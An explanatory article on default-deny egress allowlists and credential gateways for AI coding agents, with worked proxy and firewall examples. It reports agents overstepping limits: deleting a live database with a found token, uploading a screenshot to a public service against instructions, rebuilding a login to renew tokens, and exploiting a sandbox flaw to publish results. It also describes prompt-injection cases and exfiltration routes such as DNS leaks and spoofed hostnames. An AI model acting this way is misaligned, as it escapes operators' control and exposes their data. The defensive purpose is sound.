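# Default-deny network access and central credential management for AI agents

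## What are the two controls, and what do they protect against?

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and calls tools in a loop to complete a task. With access to a command line, it can do most of what a person at the same keyboard can do, including sending files to strangers and using any password it finds. Two controls limit the damage when something goes wrong. The first is a default-deny network policy, which blocks every outgoing connection unless its destination is on a list of permitted destinations, called the allowlist. The second is central credential management, which keeps API keys (secret strings that give anyone who has them access to a service) in a service separate from the environment where the agent runs commands.

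### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how such a job starts in Codex, the company's coding agent. The service prepares a container (a closed-off environment with its own files and processes) holding a copy of the project's repository, applies an internet setting, and only then starts the agent. A typical coding agent reads the bug report and the relevant code, installs the packages the project depends on, runs the tests, edits the code until they pass, and pushes the change back to GitHub.

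An AI agent calls a model between actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The program around the model keeps a list of messages, starting with standing instructions and the user's request. It sends the list to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the output to the list, and repeats until the task is complete or it reaches its step limit.

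The container in this example is the agent's *workspace*. Other products use a virtual machine or a directory on the developer's laptop. The *sandbox* is the technical boundary that limits what programs in the workspace can read, write and connect to. Traffic leaving the workspace is *egress*. To fix the bug, the agent needs egress to a package registry, the model provider and GitHub. It also needs keys, usually one for the model and one for GitHub.

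Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*, an open-source sandbox for such jobs, that each of these needs can also lead to harm. Data can leave through the same network that brings packages in, and the agent can send away any key it can read. When the agent pushes its finished work, the change can alter files that nobody has reviewed. Security engineers use the term *exfiltration* for data or secrets leaving the workspace for someone who should not have them.

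### Three sources of harm

Text that the agent reads can mislead it. The output of every tool call is added to the same list of messages as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four of the agents they examined. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits it by putting instructions where the agent will read and follow them.

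OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for Codex, has an example that matches the bug fix exactly. A user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub. The issue includes a short script that reportedly produces an error, with a request to run it and provide the output. The script sends the project's latest commit, meaning the most recent saved change, to an outside website, and no step of the attack uses a key. The request looks normal because debugging often involves running a script from a bug report. OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit's message, but the command in the example would also send the changed code. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, describes the attack as exfiltration of the whole commit.

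How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and on how many times the attacker tries. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which Adversa AI researchers hid instructions in a web page and had GitHub's Copilot command-line agent read it. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user does not see which of these models is running. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports much lower success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The 5–6% figure is probably more relevant to a public bug tracker, where anyone can post as often as they like.

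Malicious software running beside the agent is a different problem, and training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't stop it, because the software runs without going through the model. Installing a package can run a stranger's code in the workspace, with the same access to files and the network as the agent. A family of worms called Shai-Hulud has spread this way through npm, the registry that supplies most JavaScript projects. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that one variant compromised more than 400 packages in August 2026. Together those packages have over two billion installs a month, though that figure measures their popularity, not the number of infected machines. The worm searches settings, environment variables and live memory for publishing tokens and cloud keys, and sends what it finds to the attacker, according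 to *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026). By September the family was scanning 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

An agent can also pursue its goal in an unwanted way without any attacker being involved. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes several such cases from their work on Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. In one case, the agent was asked to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The screenshot was a test image, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's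 data.

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports a more damaging case from April 2026, as described by Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. A coding agent doing routine development work found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups.

Anthropic divides the risks differently. It groups prompt injection with conventional attacks on the agent's software, and adds the risk that a user will direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The exact division matters less for the two controls because they act at the boundary of the workspace. For example, a key that never enters the workspace cannot leak from it, regardless of who or what tries to extract it.

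### Where a request may go, and with what authority

The network policy controls where requests from the workspace can go, and credential management controls what those requests are authorized to do. When the agent pushes its bug fix, the network policy determines whether it can connect to GitHub. The token sent with the request determines what GitHub will allow, which might be changing one repository or deleting every repository the company owns. Under central management, a credential gateway holds the token and completes the authenticated request on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees the token.

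An attacker may mislead the agent or get malicious software into the workspace. The table shows what the attacker then gains under each combination of the two controls.

| | Key inside the workspace | Key outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| **Network open** | Can send out the code and the key, then use the key from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it | Can send out the code, and can misuse the key through the workspace, but cannot take the key away |
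| **Network restricted** | Can use the key at the allowed destinations, and may be able to pass the key or the code out through one of them | Can do only what the allowed destinations permit, with the authority that the gateway grants or with an account of the attacker's own |

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) covers two real systems whose agents could run arbitrary code with excessive privileges and unrestricted access to files and outbound network connections. It concludes that these conditions made prompt injection and tool misuse significantly worse.

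Moving the keys out while leaving the network open gives the worm fewer secrets to steal. It doesn't stop the attack in OpenAI's bug report example, because that script needs only a connection and the code, which has to be in the workspace for the agent to work on it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for securing agents on shared computing clusters, accordingly treats network policy as the most direct way to block the exfiltration step. Its design lets an agent reach only the cluster's name-lookup service, a gateway that mediates its actions, and a short list of named hosts, typically just the model provider.

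Restricting the network while leaving the keys inside fails because, as Mehta and Agarwal observe, a thief would often send a stolen credential to a place that the agent must be able to reach anyway. For example, the agent needs GitHub to push the fix, and anyone can open an account there. Sometimes the thief doesn't even need to move the key, since it already works at the allowed destination. Damage can also happen without a thief, as in the PocketOS deletion. A network policy that left out the database host would presumably have stopped the agent, but if the task had required that host, the policy would have allowed the deletion. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have helped in both cases.

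The rule that credentials stay outside the workspace has to cover stray copies as well as the keys that someone deliberately gave the agent. The PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the task. To prevent this, Ghosh's system leaves out known types of credential file when it copies a project into the workspace. Anthropic argues, in describing the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, that file isolation and network isolation depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as login keys without network isolation, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access without file isolation.

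Even with both controls in place, an agent can do harm, because an action can be permitted, properly authorised and still wrong. Mehta and Agarwal describe an agent they had told to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It stole nothing and made no forbidden connections, so neither control would have stopped it. For now, their product requires a person to approve every change to production systems.

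### Why the controls sit outside the model

Developers do tell agents not to send code to strangers. This is simpler than adding the two controls and probably helps somewhat, but the model may not follow the instruction. Pirch and colleagues note that security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only through the model, so text that arrives later can override it. The guidance can also fail without any conflicting text. In the screenshot case, Mehta and Agarwal report that the prompt prohibited what the agent did, but the network still allowed it.

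Training the model to recognise attacks is a stronger defence, but it can fail when the malicious instruction comes from the user. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt read like routine setup instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says the model's defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. The exercise used a single prompt, so the result doesn't estimate how often injections work in general. It does show that a model that resists hidden text well can still fail almost every time when the request seems to come from its user. In Anthropic's view, only controls in the environment could have stopped the attack, namely a network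 policy that blocked the outgoing request and file restrictions that kept the credentials out of reach.

Asking a person to approve each action doesn't ensure careful review. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automated mode that judges actions in the user's place catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens, but misses roughly one case in six.

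A default-deny policy blocks any connection it does not list, without anyone having to judge at that moment whether the connection is part of an attack. If the website in OpenAI's bug report is not on the list, the script fails even if the agent believed the report. The same rule would also block a legitimate upload to that website.

The controls need to be outside the agent's reach as well as outside the model, because an agent that runs commands may be able to tamper with any program it can access. Mehta and Agarwal learned this from an early version of their product, in which the software that fetched credentials sat on a filesystem the agent could read. When the agent's GitHub token expired during a test, the agent studied that software, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. The team has since moved the agent's commands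 into a separate virtual machine and keeps the policy and credentials outside it.

The boundary can have flaws, and more capable models are better at finding them. OpenAI reports that one of its models, told to post its results only to Slack, spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then submitted the results to a public GitHub repository. Earlier models had given up on that step.

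## Why deny by default instead of blocking known bad destinations?

The alternative to a default-deny policy with an allowlist is a *denylist*, which names the destinations to block and allows all other connections. Either policy can stop the script in OpenAI's bug report example if somebody has already identified the attacker's website. But if nobody thought about a destination when writing the policy, a denylist allows connections to it, while a default-deny policy blocks them.

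### Blocking as the rule, access as the exception

The case for denying access by default is decades older than AI agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of these, *fail-safe defaults*, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A program starts with no access, and the system defines the conditions under which it gets some. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will give some parts of it too little thought, and that those parts are safer if access is denied by default. Under this principle, designers also have to justify granting access rather than refusing it.

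NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, applies the same idea to network traffic. Under its entry SC-7(5), organisations should deny incoming and outgoing traffic by default and allow it by exception, so that only essential and approved connections get through.

In "deny by default", "default" means what happens to a connection that no rule mentions, not a factory setting that the user can change. A policy that follows SC-7(5) blocks such a connection and allows only listed exceptions, whereas a policy that blocks only a list of malicious sites lets it through.

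### Why the two mistakes are unequal

Suppose two companies run the bug-fixing agent from the previous section. The first blocks a paste site (a website where anyone can post text) because it knows thieves often leave stolen data there, but it leaves the rest of the internet open. The second allows connections only to the model provider, GitHub and the package registry. An attacker registers a new domain and, the same day, posts a bug report with a script that sends code to that domain.

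The script works at the company with the denylist because the domain didn't exist the day before, so it could not have been on the list. The agent goes on to fix the bug, the tests pass, and the developer sees a successful job. The other company's allowlist blocks the connection, even though nobody there has heard of the domain either.

If the company with the allowlist had forgotten the package registry, the first installation would have failed with a connection error, and someone would have added the missing rule. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying by default because a mistake in a system that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which people may never notice in normal use.

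A denylist also can't be completed, because it would have to contain every address an attacker could use, and the attacker can always register another. An allowlist only has to contain the destinations the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing mainly about stored information, which an administrator could at least count. Their argument is probably stronger for egress, because no administrator can count every destination on the internet.

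This argument applies to missing rules, but not to rules that are too broad. If a company allows all of a cloud provider's storage addresses because its agent needs one, the agent can reach the others too, and nobody will notice that either.

Default deny also works only if the policy is actually enforced. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026) describes tests of several ways to cut off an agent's network access on Linux. One was supposed to block the network but let everything through. An operator therefore needs to try a forbidden connection and confirm that it fails.

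A failed connection may also be harder to notice with an agent than with an ordinary program, because the agent sees the error first. It might skip the tests that needed a package it couldn't download, then report that the job is done. Operators can catch such cases more easily if they log refused connections and read the log.

### Addresses that no attacker chose

The new domain in the example belonged to an attacker, but agents also try to reach unexpected destinations when no attacker is involved. Several people observed this in 2026 with Qwen 3.8, a family of models from Alibaba that anyone can download and run.

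The best-known case comes from *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian AI company Cohere published on 26 October 2026. Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts, where the task was to write a rule that detects malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

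The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. On a machine with normal access, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed." Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its evaluation runs, and the same prompt produced a normal detection rule when Cohere ran it again. At that rate, a team whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would expect fewer than one such attempt every ten days.

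Some users had already seen similar behaviour more often. InsiderLLM collected three reports from people running agents on their own machines:

- In August, a user described a smaller Qwen 3.8 model that fetched invented Alibaba Cloud addresses 16 times in one session, in place of the documentation page it had named.
- The developer of a plugin that blocks these addresses recorded 367 attempts by a compressed version of Flash-Next.
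- One project logged 11 attempts by a model that its bug report doesn't name. One of those requests carried a fragment of the page the agent was working on, and none carried a secret.

These are individual logs, and two involve models that other people had compressed, so they are weak evidence of how often the original models do this. The known harm is also limited to one fragment of a working file.

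Nobody outside Alibaba knows the cause. Bot Mutiny reports that Cohere can't tell whether the behaviour is deliberate or left over from training, and that researchers whom TechCrunch consulted think a leftover is more likely. In one follow-up test, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a download command and let it write the rest. Adding the option that saves the download to a file raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%, and the share matching Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. This seems to fit the leftover explanation, because a model that had learned from records of Alibaba's own download tools might well behave this way, but it doesn't rule out intent.

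Cohere also sells models that compete with Qwen, and critics raised this conflict of interest within hours, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). Cohere did publish the record of the run and a script for reproducing its test. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The cause matters for deciding whether to trust the model, but much less for choosing a network policy. Before August, a company would have had little reason to block Alibaba Cloud's storage, which is an ordinary commercial service. Even after the August reports, a rule that blocked only the reported address would have missed Cohere's case, because the address in Cohere's test was a different one, in Beijing. Blocking all of Alibaba Cloud would have caught both cases, but it would also have blocked every legitimate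 service that uses it. An allowlist for a coding agent would have stopped both even if nobody knew about Qwen's behavior, unless the project itself used Alibaba Cloud.

### Two systems with open outbound access

The Qwen cases show agents trying unexpected connections. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* adds evidence of what a determined attacker can do with an open network. In 2025, a team at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products, with permission, to find their weaknesses.

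One product was a GitHub assistant that finds the relevant code and proposes a fix when a developer tags a bug report. The testers had its source code and attacked a separate copy, so they didn't affect real users. They acted both as an outsider who can only post bug reports and as a repository owner.

The product's developers had let the assistant run only a short list of commands and had blocked certain dangerous options within them. The testers found an unblocked option that had much the same effect as a blocked one. An outsider could use it to write a bug report that made the assistant run any code. The developers had made the mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, but with command options instead of network destinations.

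Open egress then made the break-in more serious because it let the testers connect the assistant's container to their own server on the internet and control the container from there. The container could also reach internal cloud storage, which held copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

The other product let customers build their own agents, which could run Python code. Its container had no outbound restrictions either. When the testers asked for code that would open an outbound connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let customers run code without involving the model.

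The development team relied on its existing cloud infrastructure, which included tools for detecting unusual behaviour, but these flagged none of the activity because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The missing network rule also went unnoticed, as we would expect from the unequal-errors argument, because it broke nothing and so gave no one a reason to look for it.

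The study is limited evidence for default-deny because it covers only two products and the testers didn't repeat their attacks with a restricted network. An allowlist would have blocked the connection to the testers' server, but it would not have stopped the assistant from running their code. It would have protected the internal storage only if it also covered destinations inside the company's network. The assistant also posts its answers on GitHub, so an attacker could have tried to get data out in a comment.

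### When nobody can list the destinations in advance

An ordinary application has a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent writes new code in response to whatever it reads. This makes an allowlist hard to write, and a common objection is that nobody can predict what an agent will need. But the IBM team gives the same difference as a reason why agents are dangerous, so it also makes an open network risky.

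The objection to default-deny is largely right for open-ended research. An agent surveying a market or a scientific literature follows links, and the most useful page may be on a site its operator has never heard of. A strict allowlist would block too many such sites for the agent to do its task, and a list long enough to prevent that would offer little protection. It probably makes more sense to give such an agent wide access to the web and keep private code, customer data and keys out of its workspace.

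Coding is more predictable because most jobs on a project need the same few destinations, and the list changes mainly when the project starts to use a new service or package source. An operator can record what the agent contacts during ordinary jobs, review the results, and allow those destinations. The developers of the GitHub assistant similarly built their list of permitted commands from those that agents often used in benchmark runs. Their experience also shows that a record of normal use can identify which entries the agent needs, but not what else those entries would let it do.

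Operations work can be even narrower, as the very short allowlist in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* shows. Agents can still have real needs that nobody expected. Microsoft's agent, for example, needed to read a screenshot and uploaded it to a free public service. An allowlist written in advance would probably have missed that need, but a refused connection would have let the engineers decide how to meet it, such as by giving the agent an approved tool for reading images.

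The harder problem may be keeping the list narrow and understandable. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* also examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as its code stood in February 2026. OpenClaw relies heavily on allowlists, with separate rules for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, and complicated rules for which takes precedence. Users may loosen the protection or write a policy that doesn't match what they intended, and an automated audit can miss this because the policy is technically valid. This qualifies the claim that a missing allow rule "gets fixed". Someone tired of failed jobs may fix it by allowing far more than the job needs, so the process for granting exceptions matters.

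### What official guidance asks for

NIST's rule is current, but it covers computer systems in general and doesn't mention AI agents. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists version 5.2.0 of the SP 800-53 catalogue as current, last modified on 11 May 2026. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of different importance. myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* lists SC-7(5) in the moderate-impact and high-impact baselines, but not in the low-impact one.

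Each organisation can choose to apply the rule at the network's "managed interfaces", such as firewalls and gateways, or to particular systems that it names. If a company applied the rule only at the edge of its office network, the allowlist would have to include everything that any employee or program needs, and an agent on that network could reach all of it. To get a list that fits the agent's task, the company has to apply the rule to the agent's workspace.

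A related NIST publication, SP 800-171, comes closer to requiring this. It sets security requirements for organisations outside the federal government that handle sensitive government information. Requirement 3.13.6 of Revision 2, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, applies the same deny-all rule at a system's boundary and at identified points inside it.

Other controls in SP 800-53 address some of the weaknesses of an allowlist. SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test regularly whether data can get out. SC-7(18) requires that a broken firewall or gateway not leave the system insecure. SC-7(9) covers detecting and blocking outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, and identifying the internal users responsible. The catalogue therefore still includes blocking known threats, in addition to default-deny.

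Guidance specifically for agents was less settled when Chhabra, Datta and colleagues surveyed the field in *Agentic AI Security* (2025). They describe NIST's generative AI profile as baseline guidance and say that adapting such frameworks to autonomous agents "remains a work in progress." The IBM team's advice is more specific but has no official status. The team recommends that every agent deployment restrict outbound access to explicitly authorised endpoints, and that operators treat any code an agent runs as untrusted.

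## How is a default-deny network policy enforced?

A default-deny policy only works if something outside the agent's control refuses the connections that the policy doesn't list. Most setups use an *egress proxy*, a program outside the workspace that receives outgoing requests and forwards or refuses them. The proxy can only refuse requests that reach it, so other layers have to block every route around it.

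### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs `npm install` to download a package from `registry.npmjs.org`, which is on the allowlist. In the same workspace, the script from the bug report tries to send the project's code to a domain that the attacker registered that morning. The network policy should allow the download and block the upload.

*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, from the software consultancy INNOQ, describes a small setup with nearly all the layers. An INNOQ developer runs coding agents in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac and the open-source proxy Squid on the Mac itself.

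The download starts in the npm process. Many command-line tools read a proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which the developer sets inside the virtual machine. npm then connects to the registry through the proxy. The build tool Gradle needed the proxy's address in its own settings file as well. If these settings are missing and the other layers are in place, the download fails, which is inconvenient but safe. But if the settings are the only layer, the attacker's script can ignore them and connect directly.

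OpenAI ran into this problem when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that needed no administrator rights and so couldn't use the Windows firewall. It pointed the proxy variables at an address where nothing was listening, made Git's SSH connections fail immediately, and put dummy versions of two file-transfer and login programs where Windows would find them before the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory" because a program could open its own connection, as some harmless programs with their own networking code would have done.

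The current version of Codex uses a Windows Firewall rule, which can apply to a user or to a program. Neither option worked at first, because the agent's commands ran under the developer's own account. A rule for that account would have cut off the developer too, and a rule for Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer. Codex now creates a separate Windows user for commands that should have no network access, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from that user. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

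On Linux, a sandbox can remove the direct route by putting the agent's processes in a *network namespace*, which has its own network interfaces and routes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes this arrangement in OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. The namespace's only connection is a virtual link to the proxy, so a program that ignores the environment variables still can't reach anything else. The open-source tool agent-sandbox has a mode with no outside network interface, in which requests reach a proxy on the host through a special file called a Unix socket. The missing route also stopped Qwen's upload in Cohere's test.

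A virtual machine usually comes with an ordinary internet connection, so a firewall has to restrict it. INNOQ's firewall drops all outgoing packets except those for traffic inside the machine, connections that are already open, name lookups, local Docker networks, and the proxy's address and port. Without this firewall, the script could have reached the attacker's website directly.

The firewall runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent with administrator rights could rewrite the firewall's rules. The developer therefore gives the agent an account with few privileges and checks that only the administrator can change the firewall files. A firewall outside the virtual machine would be safer, since the agent would first have to break out of the machine to change it.

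Programs also need the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn names into addresses. A lookup for a name under an attacker's domain normally ends up at the attacker's DNS server. A program can therefore leak data by putting the data in a name it looks up, even if it can't connect to anything.

Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, tested a private network on Amazon's cloud that had no internet gateway and no public addresses. In October 2026, he ran probes from a container and its host machine. Neither could connect to any of the public addresses he tried, or query a public DNS server directly. Both could still look up `example.com`, because Amazon gives every such network a resolver that looks up public names. Mikhalev blocked these lookups with a DNS firewall that allows only Amazon's own names.

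INNOQ's setup allows all DNS lookups, but the developer plans to restrict them. A workspace that sends all its traffic through a proxy often needs no public DNS, because the proxy can look up the names itself.

npm now sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request to relay encrypted traffic to a given host and port. Squid checks that the request came from the sandbox, that it specifies port 443 (the standard port for encrypted web traffic), and that the host is on the allowlist. It accepts the request for the registry and refuses the one for the attacker's domain. If the proxy stopped running, neither request would get out, and the agent would have to work offline.

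Squid also logs each refusal. The developer reads this log to find destinations that the agent legitimately needs, and has rarely had to change the 12-entry list. Without the log, the policy would still block the upload, but nobody would know that a script had tried to send code to a stranger.

### What each kind of filter can see

A filter can allow or block traffic based on the destination's IP address, the hostname that a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection, or the full request after decryption.

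| Filter checks | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The address and port of the destination | Services change addresses, and unrelated sites can share one |
| Hostname in the TLS handshake | The name the program gives, plus the address and port | The program can give a false name, and newer handshakes can hide the real one |
| Full request after interception | The method, path, headers and content | It needs extra certificates, breaks some programs and exposes private data to the proxy |

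A program can't usefully fake the destination IP address, because its traffic goes to that address. But it's hard to tell from an address who runs the site. The INNOQ developer gave up on approving individual addresses partly because it was impossible to tell which domains they belonged to.

ccvm's *Egress control* describes a way to write rules with names but enforce them by address. ccvm, which runs Claude Code in a virtual machine, looks up the allowed names once at launch and gives the resulting addresses to its firewall. This is simple, but a service that changes its address during a long session may become unreachable. The firewall also can't separate sites that share an address, which is common on content delivery networks (CDNs), where the same servers deliver many companies' websites.

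Hostname filtering relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a program opens a TLS connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate. A filter can read this name without decrypting the traffic. But the program chooses the name, so malicious code can connect to an attacker's server and send the name of an allowed site.

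The filter therefore has to check the name against the address. In Guidi's software for running isolated virtual machines, described in *Moon MCHN* (2026), the filter looks up the claimed name itself and trusts it only if the result matches the address the program is connecting to.

Until version 0.3.1, released in December 2026, this check had two flaws. The filter looked up every name before doing anything else, and all the virtual machines shared a limit of 32 simultaneous lookups. One machine could use up the limit with slow lookups, and the filter would then refuse legitimate connections from the others.

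The other flaw let a machine reach a site that the user had denied. The filter compared a name with the denylist only after a lookup had confirmed the name. On a CDN, the lookup could return a different server from the one the machine was contacting. The filter then discarded the name and checked only the address, which might be on the allowlist. Guidi's fix refuses any connection that presents a denied name, without a lookup, and uses a lookup to verify a name only when that name would be the reason for allowing the connection.

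A proxy that handles `CONNECT` requests avoids part of this problem because it looks up the requested name and makes the connection itself. If the program gives a false name, it reaches the real owner of that name. But once the tunnel is open, the program can give a different name inside it, and a CDN server might then deliver a different site.

Encrypted Client Hello, an extension to TLS, encrypts the real site name and leaves visible only a general name belonging to the hosting provider. A default-deny filter will block such a connection unless someone has allowed the general name. Allowing that name could open every site the provider serves this way. Programs usually learn through DNS that a site supports the extension, so an operator who controls DNS can withhold that information and make most programs use an ordinary handshake.

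To see the full request, the proxy has to perform *TLS interception*. It presents its own certificate in place of the site's, decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The proxy can then detect whether a request reads from GitHub or writes to it, which a hostname filter can't distinguish. OpenShell can restrict requests by method and path. For GraphQL, a type of interface where reads and deletions can go to the same web address, it can check the operation named in the request. NVIDIA warns that without this inspection, an agent can send any data through a connection the proxy has allowed.

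Interception has three main costs:

- **Certificates.** Every program in the workspace has to trust the proxy's certificate authority, the issuer of its substitute certificates. The INNOQ developer decided against interception mainly for this reason. OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox and sets six environment variables, because tools such as Node.js, Git and curl look for trusted certificates in different places.
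- **Compatibility.** Some programs accept only one particular certificate, and some services require the program to present its own. OpenShell can leave these connections encrypted, but then it can't inspect them or add keys to them (the technique behind central credential management).
- **Privacy.** The proxy can read source code, prompts, passwords and customer data, so the operator has to protect the proxy and its logs as carefully as the data itself. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could also impersonate websites to the programs that trust it. A separate authority for each sandbox limits that damage to one workspace.

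A hostname rule is probably enough for the package registry, since the agent mostly downloads public files from it. Interception is more useful for GitHub, where one hostname gives access to both the company's repository and an attacker's.

### A worked example: the Codex proxy

When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, it can send network traffic from the agent's commands through a proxy with domain rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an exact hostname in a rule matches only itself. A rule for `*.example.org` matches subdomains such as `build.example.org` but not `example.org`, while `**.example.org` matches both. A single `*` allows any public host that no other rule denies. If one rule allows a host and another denies it, the proxy denies it, even if the allow rule is more specific.

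Suppose a company writes the policy below for the bug-fixing agent, with `example.org` standing for the company's own domain.

```
registry.npmjs.org    allow
**.github.com         allow
gist.github.com       deny
*.example.org         allow
```

| Request goes to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | An exact rule lists it |
| `gist.github.com` | Blocked | The deny rule overrides the rule for all of GitHub |
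| `example.org` | Blocked | The single-star form covers only subdomains |
| `build.example.org`, at the private address 10.0.0.8 | Blocked | The name matches a rule, but it leads to a private address |
| A domain the attacker registered today | Blocked | No rule allows it |

The private-address rule is necessary because the proxy can often reach places that the workspace can't. It might run inside a company network or on a cloud server with access to a *metadata service*, which gives programs on that server information that can include credentials. Without the rule, an attacker could point an allowed name at a private address and have the proxy make the connection. An operator can make an exception by listing an exact local IP address or `localhost`, but not by using a wildcard.

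OpenShell is more permissive here. If the user's policy lists `build.example.org` as an exact hostname, OpenShell allows connections to it even when it resolves to a private address. A wildcard rule doesn't permit this, and OpenShell always blocks the address range that cloud metadata services use. The same rules can therefore have different effects in the two products.

Codex blocks domain names whose lookup fails or returns a private address, but OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee the connection goes to the address it checked. This leaves a gap for *DNS rebinding*, in which a domain's owner answers one lookup with a public address and a later one with a private address. The proxy could approve the first address and connect to the second. OpenAI says that full protection would require pinning the connection to the checked address, and advises adding controls at a lower layer if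 hostile DNS is a concern. The risk is probably small when the list contains only a few exact names from trusted companies, because an attacker would have to control DNS for one of them. It is larger with the `*` rule, since the attacker can then use their own domain.

Network access and the proxy must be turned on separately in Codex. The proxy setting has no effect when network access is off. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can connect to anything, so a developer who writes a list of domains but forgets to enable the proxy leaves the network open.

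### Rules tied to the calling program

In the Codex policy above, any program in the workspace can use any allowed destination. OpenShell also checks which program is connecting. Each entry in its policy pairs a set of destinations with the programs allowed to use them. In an example from NVIDIA, the Python package installer pip can reach PyPI, the main Python package registry, but not GitHub's API. Claude Code can reach GitHub's API but not PyPI, and GitHub's command-line tool can also reach the API.

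The proxy identifies the program from the Linux kernel's record of which executable file the process is running, so a process can't pass the check just by changing its name. The proxy also checks the programs that launched the process and, for scripts, the command line given to the interpreter. On first use, it computes a hash of the executable file (a short fingerprint of its contents). If someone replaces the file later in the session, the hash no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

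This would stop the script in the bug report from using its own code to contact GitHub, even though GitHub is on the allowlist. It helps less if the script can call Git or another approved program to make the connection. The fingerprint also can't detect a file that was already malicious when the proxy first encountered it. NVIDIA warns that a pattern covering every program in the workspace defeats the purpose of these rules, and a rule for a general interpreter such as Python probably has much the same effect when the agent writes its own scripts.

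### Kubernetes

Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, grouped into units called *pods*, across a cluster of machines. A standard Kubernetes network policy can specify other pods in the cluster, ranges of IP addresses, and ports, but it can't specify an outside website by name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the October 2026 reference architecture from the earlier sections, argues that these policies are insufficient for outside services because the services' addresses change.

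Its design enforces the agent's short allowlist with Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes that accepts hostnames in its rules. Cilium monitors the pods' DNS lookups, records the addresses returned for allowed names, and permits connections to those addresses. It still decides by IP address, so the problem of sites sharing an address remains. The agent's pod has no route even to the cluster's own control interface.

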